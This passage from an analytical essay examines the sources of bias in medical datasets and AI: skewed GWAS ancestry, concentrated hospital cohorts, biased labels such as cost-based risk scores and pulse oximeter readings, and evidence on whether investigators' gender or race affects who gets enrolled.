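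Another approach is to count studies. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, which analysed 100,526 studies, found that 23.2% of those before 2017 had more than 10% non-European participants. By the end of 2024 the proportion was 35.1%. More studies now include other groups in reasonable numbers, but participants overall are still overwhelmingly European, so counting studies alone could make the problem look closer to being solved than it is.

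### The hospitals that supply medical AI

The patient data used to train medical AI are similarly concentrated in a few places. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms*, examined studies published between 2015 and 2019 that had trained algorithms on data from American patients. Of the 56 studies in which they could identify where the patients came from, 40 (71%) used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York. No patients came from 34 of the states.

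That count describes an earlier generation of programs. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022) gives a later, worldwide count, but does not break the United States down by state. It reviewed more than 7,000 papers on clinical AI from 2019 and found that about 41% of the databases were American and 14% Chinese. Neither count measures how concentrated the data are today, though the mostly American training images of CXR-LLaVA suggest that the pattern persists.

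Intensive care is an extreme case. Much of the research on predicting patients' outcomes there uses the MIMIC databases, which come from the same Boston hospital as the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR. An early version covers more than 40,000 patients treated between 2001 and 2012. The databases are popular because, as with MIMIC-CXR, someone has already done the privacy and legal work, and researchers anywhere can apply for access. A developer in Nairobi who wants to predict deaths in intensive care may find it easier to get records from Boston than from a local hospital. If she uses the Boston records, her program will learn from Boston patients, just as an American developer's would.

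Availability also affects the genetic data on which developers train AI. LoTempio (2026), in *The Subtle Crisis*, estimates that fewer than 5,000 whole human genomes are in the public domain, out of tens of millions that laboratories have sequenced. About 3,200 of the public genomes come from one project that sampled 26 populations. LoTempio argues that because anyone can use the public genomes, they disproportionately influence the models that developers release openly and outsiders can audit.

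The two fields are also drawing closer together. In cardiovascular GWAS published since 2024, more than half of the participants each year came from datasets linked to electronic health records, according to *Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research*. The median number of ancestry categories in such studies nearly tripled in four years, so using these datasets has probably made the participants more diverse. But it also makes sampling in genetics depend more on who has access to a doctor, and on whether that doctor's health system can afford to link its records to DNA.

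### The reply from those who blame teams

People who blame homogeneous teams can accept almost all of this and still object to the word "access", because it makes the shortage of data sound like something nobody chose. People decided to fund a cohort in Britain, and to recruit minorities in proportion to their numbers when they could have recruited more. LoTempio attributes the limits of public genomes largely to "upstream recruitment choices", some of which go back to the 1990s. The supply of money also depends on decisions. *Monitoring diversity in genome-wide association studies* cites estimates that two American agencies cancelled several hundred research projects in early 2025, at a cost of at least $4 billion. Most of the projects concerned diversity or health disparities and involved investigators or participants from under-represented groups.

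The exclusion of minority participants from UK Biobank analyses is hardest for the access view to explain. The project has already recruited these participants and analysed their DNA, so researchers who obtain the data can include them at little extra cost. Cerezo and colleagues recognise that diverse data require money and infrastructure, but they also blame researchers' choice of cohorts and their habit of analysing only Europeans. They mention a project that covered about 7,000 traits in UK Biobank across several ancestry groups, which shows that the technical obstacles can be overcome. The review *UK Biobank* likewise says that there are enough participants to study at least some conditions by ethnicity.

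*The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* attributes such exclusions to a habit of seeing minorities as deviations from a European norm. Harding makes a similar point about assumptions that a whole discipline shares. An analyst may see leaving out 35,000 people as cleaning the data, and reviewers who do the same in their own work are unlikely to object.

The argument from statistical power also treats the variant as equally common in every group, but v in the formula depends on its frequency. For a variant with frequency p that shifts the trait by b standard deviations per copy, v is roughly 2p(1 − p)b². If b is 0.1 and one European chromosome in 10,000 carries the variant, even 425,000 Europeans would give an expected z of only 0.9. If the frequency in another population is 20%, about 10,000 people from that population would give better than even odds of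 finding it. Navoly describes a real case, a variant linked to heart failure that researchers found in a study of more than 260,000 Japanese people and could not have detected in Europeans alone. An analyst who wants to discover something new may therefore do better with a smaller group that few others have studied.

Still, the fact that people made these choices does not show that different people would have chosen differently. An analyst from a minority background needs publications as much as her colleagues do, has had the same statistical training and faces the same reviewers. If she would also drop the 35,000, changing the incentives would do more to reduce the bias than changing the staff.

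UK Biobank would be a good place to test whether access or the makeup of research teams decides who is studied, because its users start with the same data. In 29% of the publications that use it, the analysis includes some people not labelled European, although in some cases they may come from another cohort. Access to UK Biobank therefore does not fully determine whom researchers study. If the researchers who include minorities differ from the rest mainly in their own backgrounds, that would support those who blame teams, whereas differences mainly in funding, statistical methods or the disease studied would strengthen the access view.

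## The view that labels and instruments matter more than who is sampled

Homogeneous teams and unequal access are both explanations for why some people are included in a dataset and others are left out. People who hold the third view accept that some groups are missing, but think that errors in what researchers record about people do more harm.

### Two equally ill groups

Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B, and 200 people in each group have a certain disease. Doctors diagnose 180 of the cases in A but only 120 in B, and they don't diagnose any healthy people. A model trained on these diagnoses will estimate the risk at 18% in A and 12% in B, although the true risk is 20% in both.

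A model that fits the labels perfectly flags exactly the people the doctors diagnosed, so its sensitivity is 90% in A and 60% in B. If the developers test it against diagnoses by the same doctors, it will score 100% accuracy in both groups, with no subgroup gap. A better model that found all 200 cases in B would score only 92% accuracy there, because 80 of its correct answers would count as false alarms.

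More data of the same kind would not help. With 100,000 people in each group, the doctors would record 18,000 cases in A and 12,000 in B. The margin of error on the 12% would shrink from about two percentage points to 0.2, but the figure would still be eight points too low. Counting every record from B twice would not change the 12% either.

Hiding each patient's group from the model works only if nothing else in the records reveals it. A model that could not distinguish A from B would estimate everyone's risk at 15%, which is equally too low for both groups. The harm to B comes from doctors missing cases at different rates in the two groups. If they missed 10% of cases in both, the model would still underestimate the risk of disease, but neither group would be at a disadvantage relative to the other.

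### An algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented real case concerns American "care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used algorithms for scoring patients' health risk. They obtained its scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of risk forward for extra care and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

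The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and past costs but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Cost was a proxy label for illness. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs the following year. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe kidney disease than white patients with the same score.

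The explanation is that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the gap averaged $1,801 a year. All of these patients had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes may include obstacles such as transport and the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

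The researchers give two estimates of what a better label would do. The better-known one is a simulation that replaced healthier white patients in the group above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real algorithm could be expected to match this, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

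For the other estimate, they trained three new models on the hospital's own data, each with a different label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
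| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

This experiment is the strongest evidence for the view. With the same patients and training method, changing the label nearly doubled the Black share. Even the last label is probably imperfect, because it comes from medical records, which may miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

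The researchers then contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers kept the model and the sample but replaced cost as the label with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial on the maker's data, and they planned to build on it for a later version of the product.

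### Pulse oximeters

In the second case the fault lies in an instrument, the pulse oximeter. It estimates blood oxygen from how much red and infrared light the body absorbs, but melanin absorbs some of this light too, which can distort the reading. *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (Tobin and Jubran, 2022) cites the two lung specialists' own 1990 report that the device was almost two and a half times less accurate in Black patients on ventilators.

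The problem became widely known in December 2020, when Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples, which measure oxygen more directly. HealthDay's *Pulse Oximeter Readings May Be Inaccurate in Black Patients* (2021) reports that the study used 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,609 patients at Michigan and 37,308 pairs from 8,392 patients in a set drawn from many hospitals. For oximeter readings between 92% and 96%, the researchers counted how often the blood sample showed a level below 88%. At Michigan this happened in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% from white patients, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). In the other set the figures were 17% and 6%.

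Later studies mostly found errors in the same direction, though often with a smaller gap. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found that the device missed low oxygen in 9.6% of measurements from Black children and 5.8% of those from white children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same pattern on the general wards of American veterans' hospitals, where patients are less ill than in intensive care. Of 18 studies of past patient records covered by *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy* (2024), a systematic review, 17 found some inaccuracy related to ethnicity, and the exception had only 194 patients. Most of this research recorded patients' race or ethnicity rather than their skin tone.

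The effect of the missed readings on patient outcomes is less certain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (2024), a meta-analysis, concludes that missed readings are probably more common in Black patients, and that patients whose low oxygen goes undetected do worse. It finds the evidence insufficient for firm conclusions about racial differences in the resulting harm.

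Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would not solve the problem. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) shows that the spread of the readings also differs between groups. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* cites a large study of patients during surgery in which the average error was +0.6 points for Black patients and −0.2 for white patients, with standard deviations of 9.1 and 6.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, subtracting each group's average error would still leave the device reading at least five points too high in about 29% of measurements from Black patients and 21% of those from white patients.

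The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in 2021 that skin pigmentation can affect pulse oximeter readings. After two expert meetings and a discussion paper, it issued draft guidance on 7 January 2025, according to its *Pulse Oximeters* page. The draft asks manufacturers to test their devices on more people and to classify participants' skin tone with both a visual scale and an objective method, as reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Devices that perform comparably across skin tones could carry a prominent statement of this on their labels.

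The guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026, and even the final version will not be legally binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October. Manufacturers have started to advertise improvements anyway. Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that Philips won clearance in July 2026 for a sensor with a claimed accuracy of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. This figure is a root-mean-square error, which combines average error and scatter, so by itself it does not show whether the sensor works equally well on light and dark skin.

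### How the readings reach models and benchmarks

Hospital monitors send oximeter readings to patients' records, and researchers copy the records into datasets. The larger set in the 2020 comparison came from eICU, a database of 200,859 intensive care admissions at 208 American hospitals. Researchers also use eICU to train models, and a developer who downloads it gets the same faulty readings that Sjoding's team measured.

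Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, tested how much vital signs reveal about race. They matched 844 Black patients in eICU with 844 white patients of similar age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, and trained models to tell the two groups apart. With oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate, their tuned model reached an AUC of 0.72. When they replaced the oximeter readings with measurements from a line in the artery, the AUC fell to 0.60. The typical oximeter reading was one percentage point higher in Black patients (99% against 98%), while the arterial measurements were nearly the same (97.6% and 97.4%). Leaving race out of a dataset therefore doesn't prevent a model from picking it up, because the instrument's error partly reveals it.

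The harm from this error depends on how developers use the oximeter reading. If they use it as an input to a model that predicts death, the model can learn that a reading of 94% is more worrying in patients whose other measurements resemble those of Black patients, because deaths are recorded reliably. The extra scatter in these patients' readings still makes the model's predictions for them less precise. But if developers define "low oxygen" as a reading below some cut-off, the error is in the label, and nothing else in the training data will correct it.

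Treatment decisions can also carry the error into labels. Sjoding notes in the University of Michigan's *Racially biased oxygen readings could be putting patients at risk* that patients with emphysema can qualify for home oxygen if their saturation is below 88%. A patient whose true level is 86% but whose oximeter shows 90% may not receive it, and her record will then look as if she did not need it. A model trained to predict who needs home oxygen would learn from that record.

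Clinicians often grade sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly falters during sleep, by counting only the disturbances that come with a large enough drop in blood oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a study of two American research cohorts that also recorded airflow. The share of disturbances with a four-point drop in oxygen, a standard threshold, was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. If a white patient scores 15 events an hour, a Black patient with the same airflow would score about 12, so a clinic that treats people who score 15 or more would treat only the white patient.

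Scoring by heart rate showed no comparable racial difference. The heart-rate measure also predicted cardiovascular events or death in Black participants in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based measures had no statistically significant association with these outcomes. This is good evidence that the standard score misses real illness in this group, but it does not prove that skin pigment is the reason.

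A benchmark built on faulty labels can also discourage anyone from fixing them. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used risk algorithms, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A company that switched to predicting illness would probably have scored worse. In the hospital experiment, the patients chosen by the illness model accounted for 12.1% of costs, compared with 16.5% for those chosen by the cost model.

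### Do teams and samples come back in?

Those who blame homogeneous teams reply that people choose labels and decide whether a device is good enough. Sajid Javid, then Britain's health minister, wrote of oximeters in 2021 that "technologies are created and developed by people". In a 2020 article, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus begin with the cost algorithm, then argue that the shortage of women and minorities in statistics and machine learning contributes directly to unfair algorithms. But their example for that claim is face-detection software that probably learned mostly from white faces, which is a problem of skewed sampling rather than a badly chosen label.

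The reply is correct that choosing a label is a decision, but there is little evidence that the decision depended on who made it. Companies, non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies all built algorithms that predicted cost. This algorithm's maker began work on a different label after outsiders showed it the figures on illness, and nothing suggests that it had to change its staff first. However, researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so the developers could have foreseen the problem. Perhaps a team with more experience of being under-treated would have. Harding expects similar people to overlook this kind of industry-wide assumption. The study did not compare teams, so it cannot settle whether a different team would have chosen differently.

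Critics have a stronger case on sampling with the oximeter. Developers first built the device with populations that were not racially diverse, so unrepresentative sampling at the design stage led to measurement errors in hospitals. A hospital dataset with the right share of Black patients still contains those errors.

Even so, a balanced group of test volunteers would not have been enough to make oximeters accurate on all skin tones. If an oximeter is accurate on light skin but reads three points too high on dark skin, the manufacturer might adjust it until the average error across all volunteers is zero. With one dark-skinned volunteer in ten, the adjustment lowers every reading by 0.3 points, and dark-skinned people still get readings 2.7 points too high. If half the volunteers have dark skin, the device reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin and 1.5 too low on light skin. Balancing the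 sample spreads the error across both groups, but removing it requires a better sensor or a way to account for skin tone. A balanced test would still have made the error easy to see if the manufacturer had checked each skin tone separately.

A lack of data also cannot explain why the problem lasted so long. Tobin and Jubran published their finding 31 years before the FDA's warning. Michael Lipnick and colleagues, whose criticisms of the new draft appear in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, date the first reports to nearly 40 years ago. The people able to act on this evidence did not. Those who blame teams can say that patients with dark skin had too little influence over the decision. It is just as possible that regulators of any background would have left alone a cheap device that seemed to work.

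Sampling more Black patients would not have corrected the cost algorithm's bias. Insurance claims recorded spending accurately for patients of both races, but Black patients received less care for the same illness, so additional records would have shown the same shortfall. Better access to data would not fix that, but equal access to treatment would make cost a fairer proxy for illness.

These cases show that a bad label or instrument can cause a large bias even when the sample is held fixed. They do not establish that labels generally do more harm than sampling, because researchers chose these cases for their bad measurements. Where labels are sound and a group is scarce, collecting more data from that group may well help more than improving the labels, and experiments that vary the mix of patients can test this.

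Finding a bad label also requires a suitable sample. Researchers found each of these faults because they had a second measurement that did not share it (counts of chronic illness, blood from an artery, or heart rate during sleep) and had it for enough people in the affected group. The Michigan half of the 2020 comparison included 276 Black patients. If it had included only 20, the same difference could easily have been mistaken for chance.

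## Do investigators' backgrounds change who is studied?

Those who blame homogeneous teams expect investigators from different groups to enrol different people, whereas the access view implies that it matters little who leads a study. Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, where researchers can compare the gender of the study's leader (the *principal investigator*) with the share of women among participants.

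### Trials led by women

In *Gender Diversity of Research Teams and Clinical Trial Enrollment*, Gupta, Jena and Sun (2025) started with 33,259 adult trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the world's largest trial registry, that began enrolling after 1 January 2007 and finished before September 2021. They excluded 20,262 that gave no information about a principal investigator, 1,308 that had more than one, and 981 whose leader's first name did not indicate gender clearly enough. Women led 3,153 (29%) of the remaining 10,708 trials.

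After adjustment for disease and starting year, women made up on average 54.1% of participants in trials led by women and 46.9% in trials led by men. The adjusted difference of 7.3 percentage points, plus or minus 0.6, hardly changed when the researchers used stricter or looser rules for guessing gender from names, tried three other programs for doing so, or left out diseases that affect only one sex. In trials with several leaders, which the researchers analysed separately, women's enrolment rose with women's involvement as leaders.

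Individual trials vary far more than this. The published margins of error imply that women's share of participants has a standard deviation of about 27 points within each group of trials. If the shares roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trial led by a woman will have a higher share of women than one led by a man only about 57% of the time.

The effect of appointing more women would also be modest. Suppose the leader's gender causes the whole difference. Raising women's share of leaders from 29% to 50% would then raise women's average share of participants by

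0.21 × 7.3 ≈ 1.5 percentage points,

from about 49% to 50.5%. It is not even certain that this would make the trials more representative. Gupta and colleagues compared percentages, not participation-to-prevalence ratios, so their figures do not show which group of trials came closer to the mix of patients who have each disease.

### How a leader might affect enrolment

A trial's leader might affect enrolment through the staff who meet patients. The registry deletes the names of site staff once a trial has finished enrolling, so Gupta and colleagues used a separate set of 24,009 trials that were still recruiting in September 2021. Women made up 73.6% of the listed site coordinators and investigators in trials led by women, and 35.7% in trials led by men. These trials had no final enrolment figures yet, so the researchers could not check whether trials with more women on staff also enrolled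 more women.

Some of that gap may be automatic, because the leader of a small trial is often the investigator listed at its only site. Suppose every trial lists two people, a leader and a coordinator, and half of the coordinators are women in both trials led by women and trials led by men. Women would then be 75% of the listed staff in trials led by women and 25% in trials led by men, even though no leader favoured anyone.

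Trial leaders can also change the rules on who may join. 48.2% of trials led by women excluded pregnant patients, compared with 53.0% of trials led by men, and the difference remained when the researchers set aside drugs known to be unsafe in pregnancy. This suggests a difference in attitude, but it is too small to explain much of the enrolment gap directly. If dropping the exclusion let pregnant patients make up a tenth of a trial's participants, which is a generous assumption, women's share of that trial would rise by about five percentage points. The difference in exclusion rates affects only about one trial in 20, so the average over all trials would rise by about a quarter of a point.

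### Names, missing leaders and topics

Guessing gender from first names produces errors, but they probably don't explain the difference between the two groups of trials. Random errors would put some trials in the wrong group, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

Missing data on trial leaders is a bigger concern, because it led the study to exclude 61% of its original trials. The remaining trials had fewer sites and participants than the excluded ones, and were less often late-stage or funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The finding is therefore least certain to apply to the large, late-stage trials that doctors rely on most when choosing treatments.

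The hardest problem is that women may choose different topics within the same disease. A trial of a way to quit smoking could recruit at a veterans' hospital or at a clinic for new mothers, with the same disease code either way. Adjusting for disease barely changed Gupta and colleagues' figures, perhaps because women and men lead trials in much the same mix of diseases, which the team's own comparison of broad disease categories supports. But the codes, which the team derived by translating each trial's keywords, may also be too crude to pick up these differences in topic. In Koning and colleagues' study of patents, such differences explained up to a third of the link with inventors' gender.

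Gupta and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be implausibly strong to explain away their result. A trial's exact topic is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but it may well explain part of it, because it can almost entirely determine who is eligible.

Topic choice counts against only some versions of the view that research teams matter. If women more often choose to study new mothers who smoke, having more women in charge would still produce more data on women, which Gupta and colleagues count as a benefit. But putting a woman in charge of a trial someone else had already designed would not have the same effect.

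### Heart disease

Cardiology is a useful test case because its trials have long enrolled too few women. Bley, Mathez and colleagues (2025), in *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials*, examined 1,593 trials published between 2018 and 2024. Women were 41.3% of participants in trials whose first or last author was a woman and 36.4% in the other trials. These figures pool all patients, so a few huge trials weigh heavily, and they are not adjusted for the heart disease each trial studied.

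The link was weaker when the researchers took account of who has each disease. The correlation between women's share of a trial's authors and its participation-to-prevalence ratio was 0.2, so either one accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Women were first authors of 44.0% of trials that over-represented women (a ratio above 1.2), 38.8% of those in the adequate range and 35.4% of those below it. Trials led by women thus tend to include more women, but not always in proportion to women's share of patients.

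Between 2018 and 2024, women's share of first authors in these trials rose from 32.4% to 43.8%, but the participation-to-prevalence ratio hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against a causal link. If having a woman in a leading position raised women's share of participants by five percentage points, having one in another tenth of all trials would raise the overall share by only half a point, which would be easy to miss.

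Spiering, van Ommen and colleagues (2024), in *Underrepresentation of women in cardiovascular disease clinical Trials*, set out to test whether masculine-sounding trial names, such as ADONIS, put women off. They asked 148 heart patients to rate the names of 148 drug trials. The names made no difference. Trials with a woman as first or last author were more likely to enrol enough women, by a ratio of 1.22, but only 16 first authors and ten last authors were women. The published range for the ratio, 1.07 to 1.38, looks too narrow for so few trials, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

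They also found that trials recruiting from outpatient clinics did better at enrolling women than those recruiting from hospital wards, by a ratio of 1.15. This fits the access view, since it concerns where a team looks for patients. More than half of the trials had sex-specific eligibility rules, ranging from excluding pregnant women to excluding all women who could become pregnant, but those trials were about as likely as the others to enrol enough women. This is another reason to doubt that exclusions explain much of the difference between trials led by men and trials led by women.

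An analysis of 136 trials of atrial fibrillation treatments also found that trials with more women among their authors tended to have more women among their participants, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Trio of Studies Suggests Further Need for Women Leaders in Heart Disease*. *Underrepresentation of women in late breaking cardiovascular clinical trials*, which covers trials from 2021, found no such difference by authors' gender, but its comparison was weak because few of the authors were women. The trials came from three major conferences, and women were four of the 68 presenting authors and eight of the 55 senior authors, according to the trade publication Patient Care.

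A rough calculation suggests that the comparison included too few trials to detect a small difference. If the participation-to-prevalence ratio typically varies by about 0.3 from one trial to the next, then with eight trials on one side and 47 on the other, a difference smaller than about 0.23 would not reach statistical significance. The null result is therefore compatible both with no effect and with the difference of roughly 0.1 that Bley and colleagues' percentages suggest. The same analysis did find a difference between types of treatment, with an average ratio of 0.61 in trials of procedures and 0.78 in trials of medicines.

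Moin and Reza (2022), in *Women and Leadership of Cardiology and Oncology Clinical Trials*, treat the link between women lead authors and women's enrolment as demonstrated, and as a practical reason to have more women in charge of trials. The link is fairly well supported, but it is a practical reason only if the leader's gender causes the higher enrolment. Funding is another possible cause. In *Representation of Women in Atrial Fibrillation Clinical Trials*, which covers 103 trials, the average participation-to-prevalence ratio was 0.95 for university-funded trials and 0.80 for trials funded by industry or government. If women lead university-funded trials more often, funding may explain part of the apparent effect of gender. However, Spiering and colleagues found no clear relation between funding and women's enrolment.

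Women who lead studies also seem more likely to report the sex of the people or animals in them. Sugimoto, Ahn and colleagues, in *Factors affecting sex-related reporting*, looked for index tags that mark a paper as concerning females, males or both. For about two million multi-author medical papers from 2008 to 2016, they could identify the gender of the first and last authors. Such a tag appeared on 60% of the papers with women in both positions and 55% of those with men in both. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for specialty, region, year and number of authors. The tags do not show whether a paper compared its results by sex. Bley and colleagues came closer to measuring this in a sample of 632 heart trials. The discussion section mentioned sex or gender in 27.8% of the papers with a woman as first or last author and 16.0% of the rest.

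### Race in psychology

Geography cannot easily explain why male and female investigators might study different people, because women and men live in the same towns and use the same hospitals. It can more easily explain differences between investigators of different races. For *Racial Inequality in Psychological Research*, Roberts, Bareket-Shavit and colleagues (2020) examined 26,380 articles on human participants published in six leading psychology journals between 1974 and 2018. They compared the race of authors and participants only in the 1,511 articles, about 6% of the total, that highlighted race in the title or abstract and included a study done in the United States.

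In those articles, people of colour made up 65% of participants when the first author was a person of colour and 48% when the first author was white. The researchers judged most authors' race from online photographs. They also emailed the authors and editors they could reach to ask how they identified themselves. A quarter replied, and their answers mostly confirmed the judgements.

The gap was widest in developmental psychology, where people of colour made up 81% of participants in studies by authors of colour and 60% in studies by white authors. In social psychology the figures were 40% and 31%, but the evidence is weaker because the authors' race was significantly associated with the share of participants of colour and not with the share of white participants, even though one share should fall by about as much as the other rises.

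Roberts and colleagues also found that 11% of articles highlighted race under editors-in-chief of colour, compared with 4% under white editors-in-chief. But only three of the 60 editors (5%) were people of colour, and the comparison did not adjust for decade or branch of psychology. In cognitive psychology journals, every editor whose race the researchers could identify was white, and less than 1% of articles highlighted race. The gap may therefore partly reflect which journals the three editors of colour ran.

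Martin (2023), in *Missing Base Rates as a Cause of Misinterpretation*, objects that Roberts and colleagues did not compare their counts with the racial make-up of the population. By his figures, white people wrote 57% of the race-related articles in developmental psychology in the 2010s and 62% of those in social psychology, but made up 65.4% of American adults aged 25 and over and 83.5% of full-time psychology faculty. White authors were therefore under-represented in this literature by then. This corrects the impression that white authors still dominate research on race, but it does not show whether an author's race affects whom they study.

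His other objection does concern that question. The United States has become more diverse, and the same population supplies editors, authors and participants. All three groups would therefore become more diverse together even if none of them influenced the others. Suppose that in an early decade 10% of authors and 20% of participants are people of colour, and that in a later decade the figures are 40% and 60%. Within each decade, white authors and authors of colour recruit exactly the same mix of people. With 100 articles from each decade, the average share of participants of colour is

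(10 × 20% + 40 × 60%) / 50 = 52% for authors of colour, and

(90 × 20% + 60 × 60%) / 150 = 36% for white authors.

Pooling the decades has produced a gap of 16 points, about the size of the real one, out of nothing.

However, Roberts and colleagues' analysis of participants adjusted for the decade and the branch of psychology, and they estimated that a difference of about 16 points remained. The growing diversity of the population is therefore unlikely to be the main reason authors of colour had more participants of colour. Martin's objection is stronger against the finding on editors, because that analysis made no such adjustment.

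Martin also points out that psychologists often recruit whoever is nearby. A university in a diverse city may find it easier both to hire psychologists of colour and to recruit participants of colour, and Roberts and colleagues did not adjust for location. Topic also complicates the comparison, as it did in the trials. A psychologist who studies how Black parents talk to their children about racism will recruit Black families whatever her own race. It is reasonable to accept that, among American articles about race, authors of colour studied more people of colour than white authors did in the same period. The reason may be their identity, their choice of subject or the city they work in. The comparison also leaves out the 94% of articles that did not meet its criteria, most of which did not highlight race.

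### Where researchers work

Geographic differences are much larger between countries than within one. Schimmelpfennig, Elbæk and colleagues (2025), in *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?*, reviewed 1,899 articles published between 2018 and 2022 in six leading management journals. Of the articles with a single identifiable country, 86% used samples from North America, Europe or Australia. Samples from the United States were nine times as common as those from China, which came second. About 0.5% of all authors were based in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East, which together have about 29% of the world's population.

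Authors based in the less-studied regions often sampled the countries where they worked, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that more diverse samples will require more diverse authors. But their records show where authors worked, not where they came from or how they identified themselves. A Nigerian professor in Chicago would be recorded as American. If she studies companies in Chicago, as her colleagues do, hiring her makes the faculty more diverse without changing the data. Funding research posts in Lagos would be more likely to change the data, but it would then be hard to tell whether the researchers' background or their location made the difference.

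The review also contains evidence that access to data can matter more than where researchers are based. American samples predominated wherever the authors were based. Nearly two-thirds of the empirical articles used only existing data, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues name public databases as one cause of narrow sampling. A professor in Seoul can use such databases to study large American companies. Many of the samples consisted of firms or patents, and only 35% of the empirical articles sampled people, so the pattern may not carry over to medicine. It does resemble how researchers worldwide use UK Biobank and the hospital records from Boston.

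To separate the effects of location and identity, a study would have to compare researchers who share a background but work in different countries, and colleagues at the same institution who have different backgrounds. The management review made neither comparison. Gupta and colleagues' study mostly avoids this problem because it concerns gender, but for the same reason it is of little use for understanding ancestry, income or nationality, where differences in access are largest.

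### When chance decides who meets whom

None of these studies assigned investigators at random, but Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned doctors. In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Alsan, Garrick and Graziani assigned Black men at a clinic in Oakland, California, to a Black or a non-Black male doctor. The men chose preventive services before they met the doctor and could choose again afterwards. The two groups chose similar numbers of services at first, but after the meeting, the men who had met a Black doctor were much more likely to want each service. The difference was greatest for the more invasive ones.

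The men were randomly assigned to doctors, so differences between the men cannot explain the result. But the doctors differed in more than race, so some of the effect may come from the particular doctors who took part. The experiment is still better evidence of causation than any comparison of authors and participants.

It is less clear how far the Oakland experiment applies to research. A man who accepts a diabetes test expects to benefit from it himself, whereas someone who gives blood to a research project mostly helps other people and may worry about what will happen to the sample. A shared background might matter more in research, where distrust can be greater, or it might matter less, because volunteers have less to gain. The men in Oakland had also already come to the clinic, so the experiment does not show whether a Black doctor would have brought in men who had stayed away.

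The effect appeared after the men had met the doctor, which suggests that conversation mattered more than knowing who the doctor was. If the same holds for research, changing only the lead investigator would do little, but changing who explains the study to patients could do more. This fits the idea that women who lead trials enrol more women partly because they work with more women at the trial sites, an explanation that Gupta and colleagues could not test.

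### Trials are not training data

This evidence comes from clinical trials, journal articles and one experiment in preventive care. None of the studies examined a dataset assembled to train an AI system.

The evidence is most relevant to datasets whose makers recruit volunteers, as UK Biobank did, because staff have to persuade people to take part. It is less relevant to datasets that researchers extract from existing records, such as MIMIC-CXR, because they don't have to persuade anyone. These researchers can still affect who is included through their choice of hospital and their rules for discarding records, but trials provide no direct evidence on either.

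An experiment on recruiters would be feasible. Researchers could give a group of hospitals the same study, budget and eligibility rules, and randomly choose which hospitals get recruiters from the under-represented group. Each hospital would list all eligible patients so that the researchers could see separately whom the staff invited and who agreed. If women's share of participants typically varies by ten points between hospitals, about 60 hospitals would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7.3 points.

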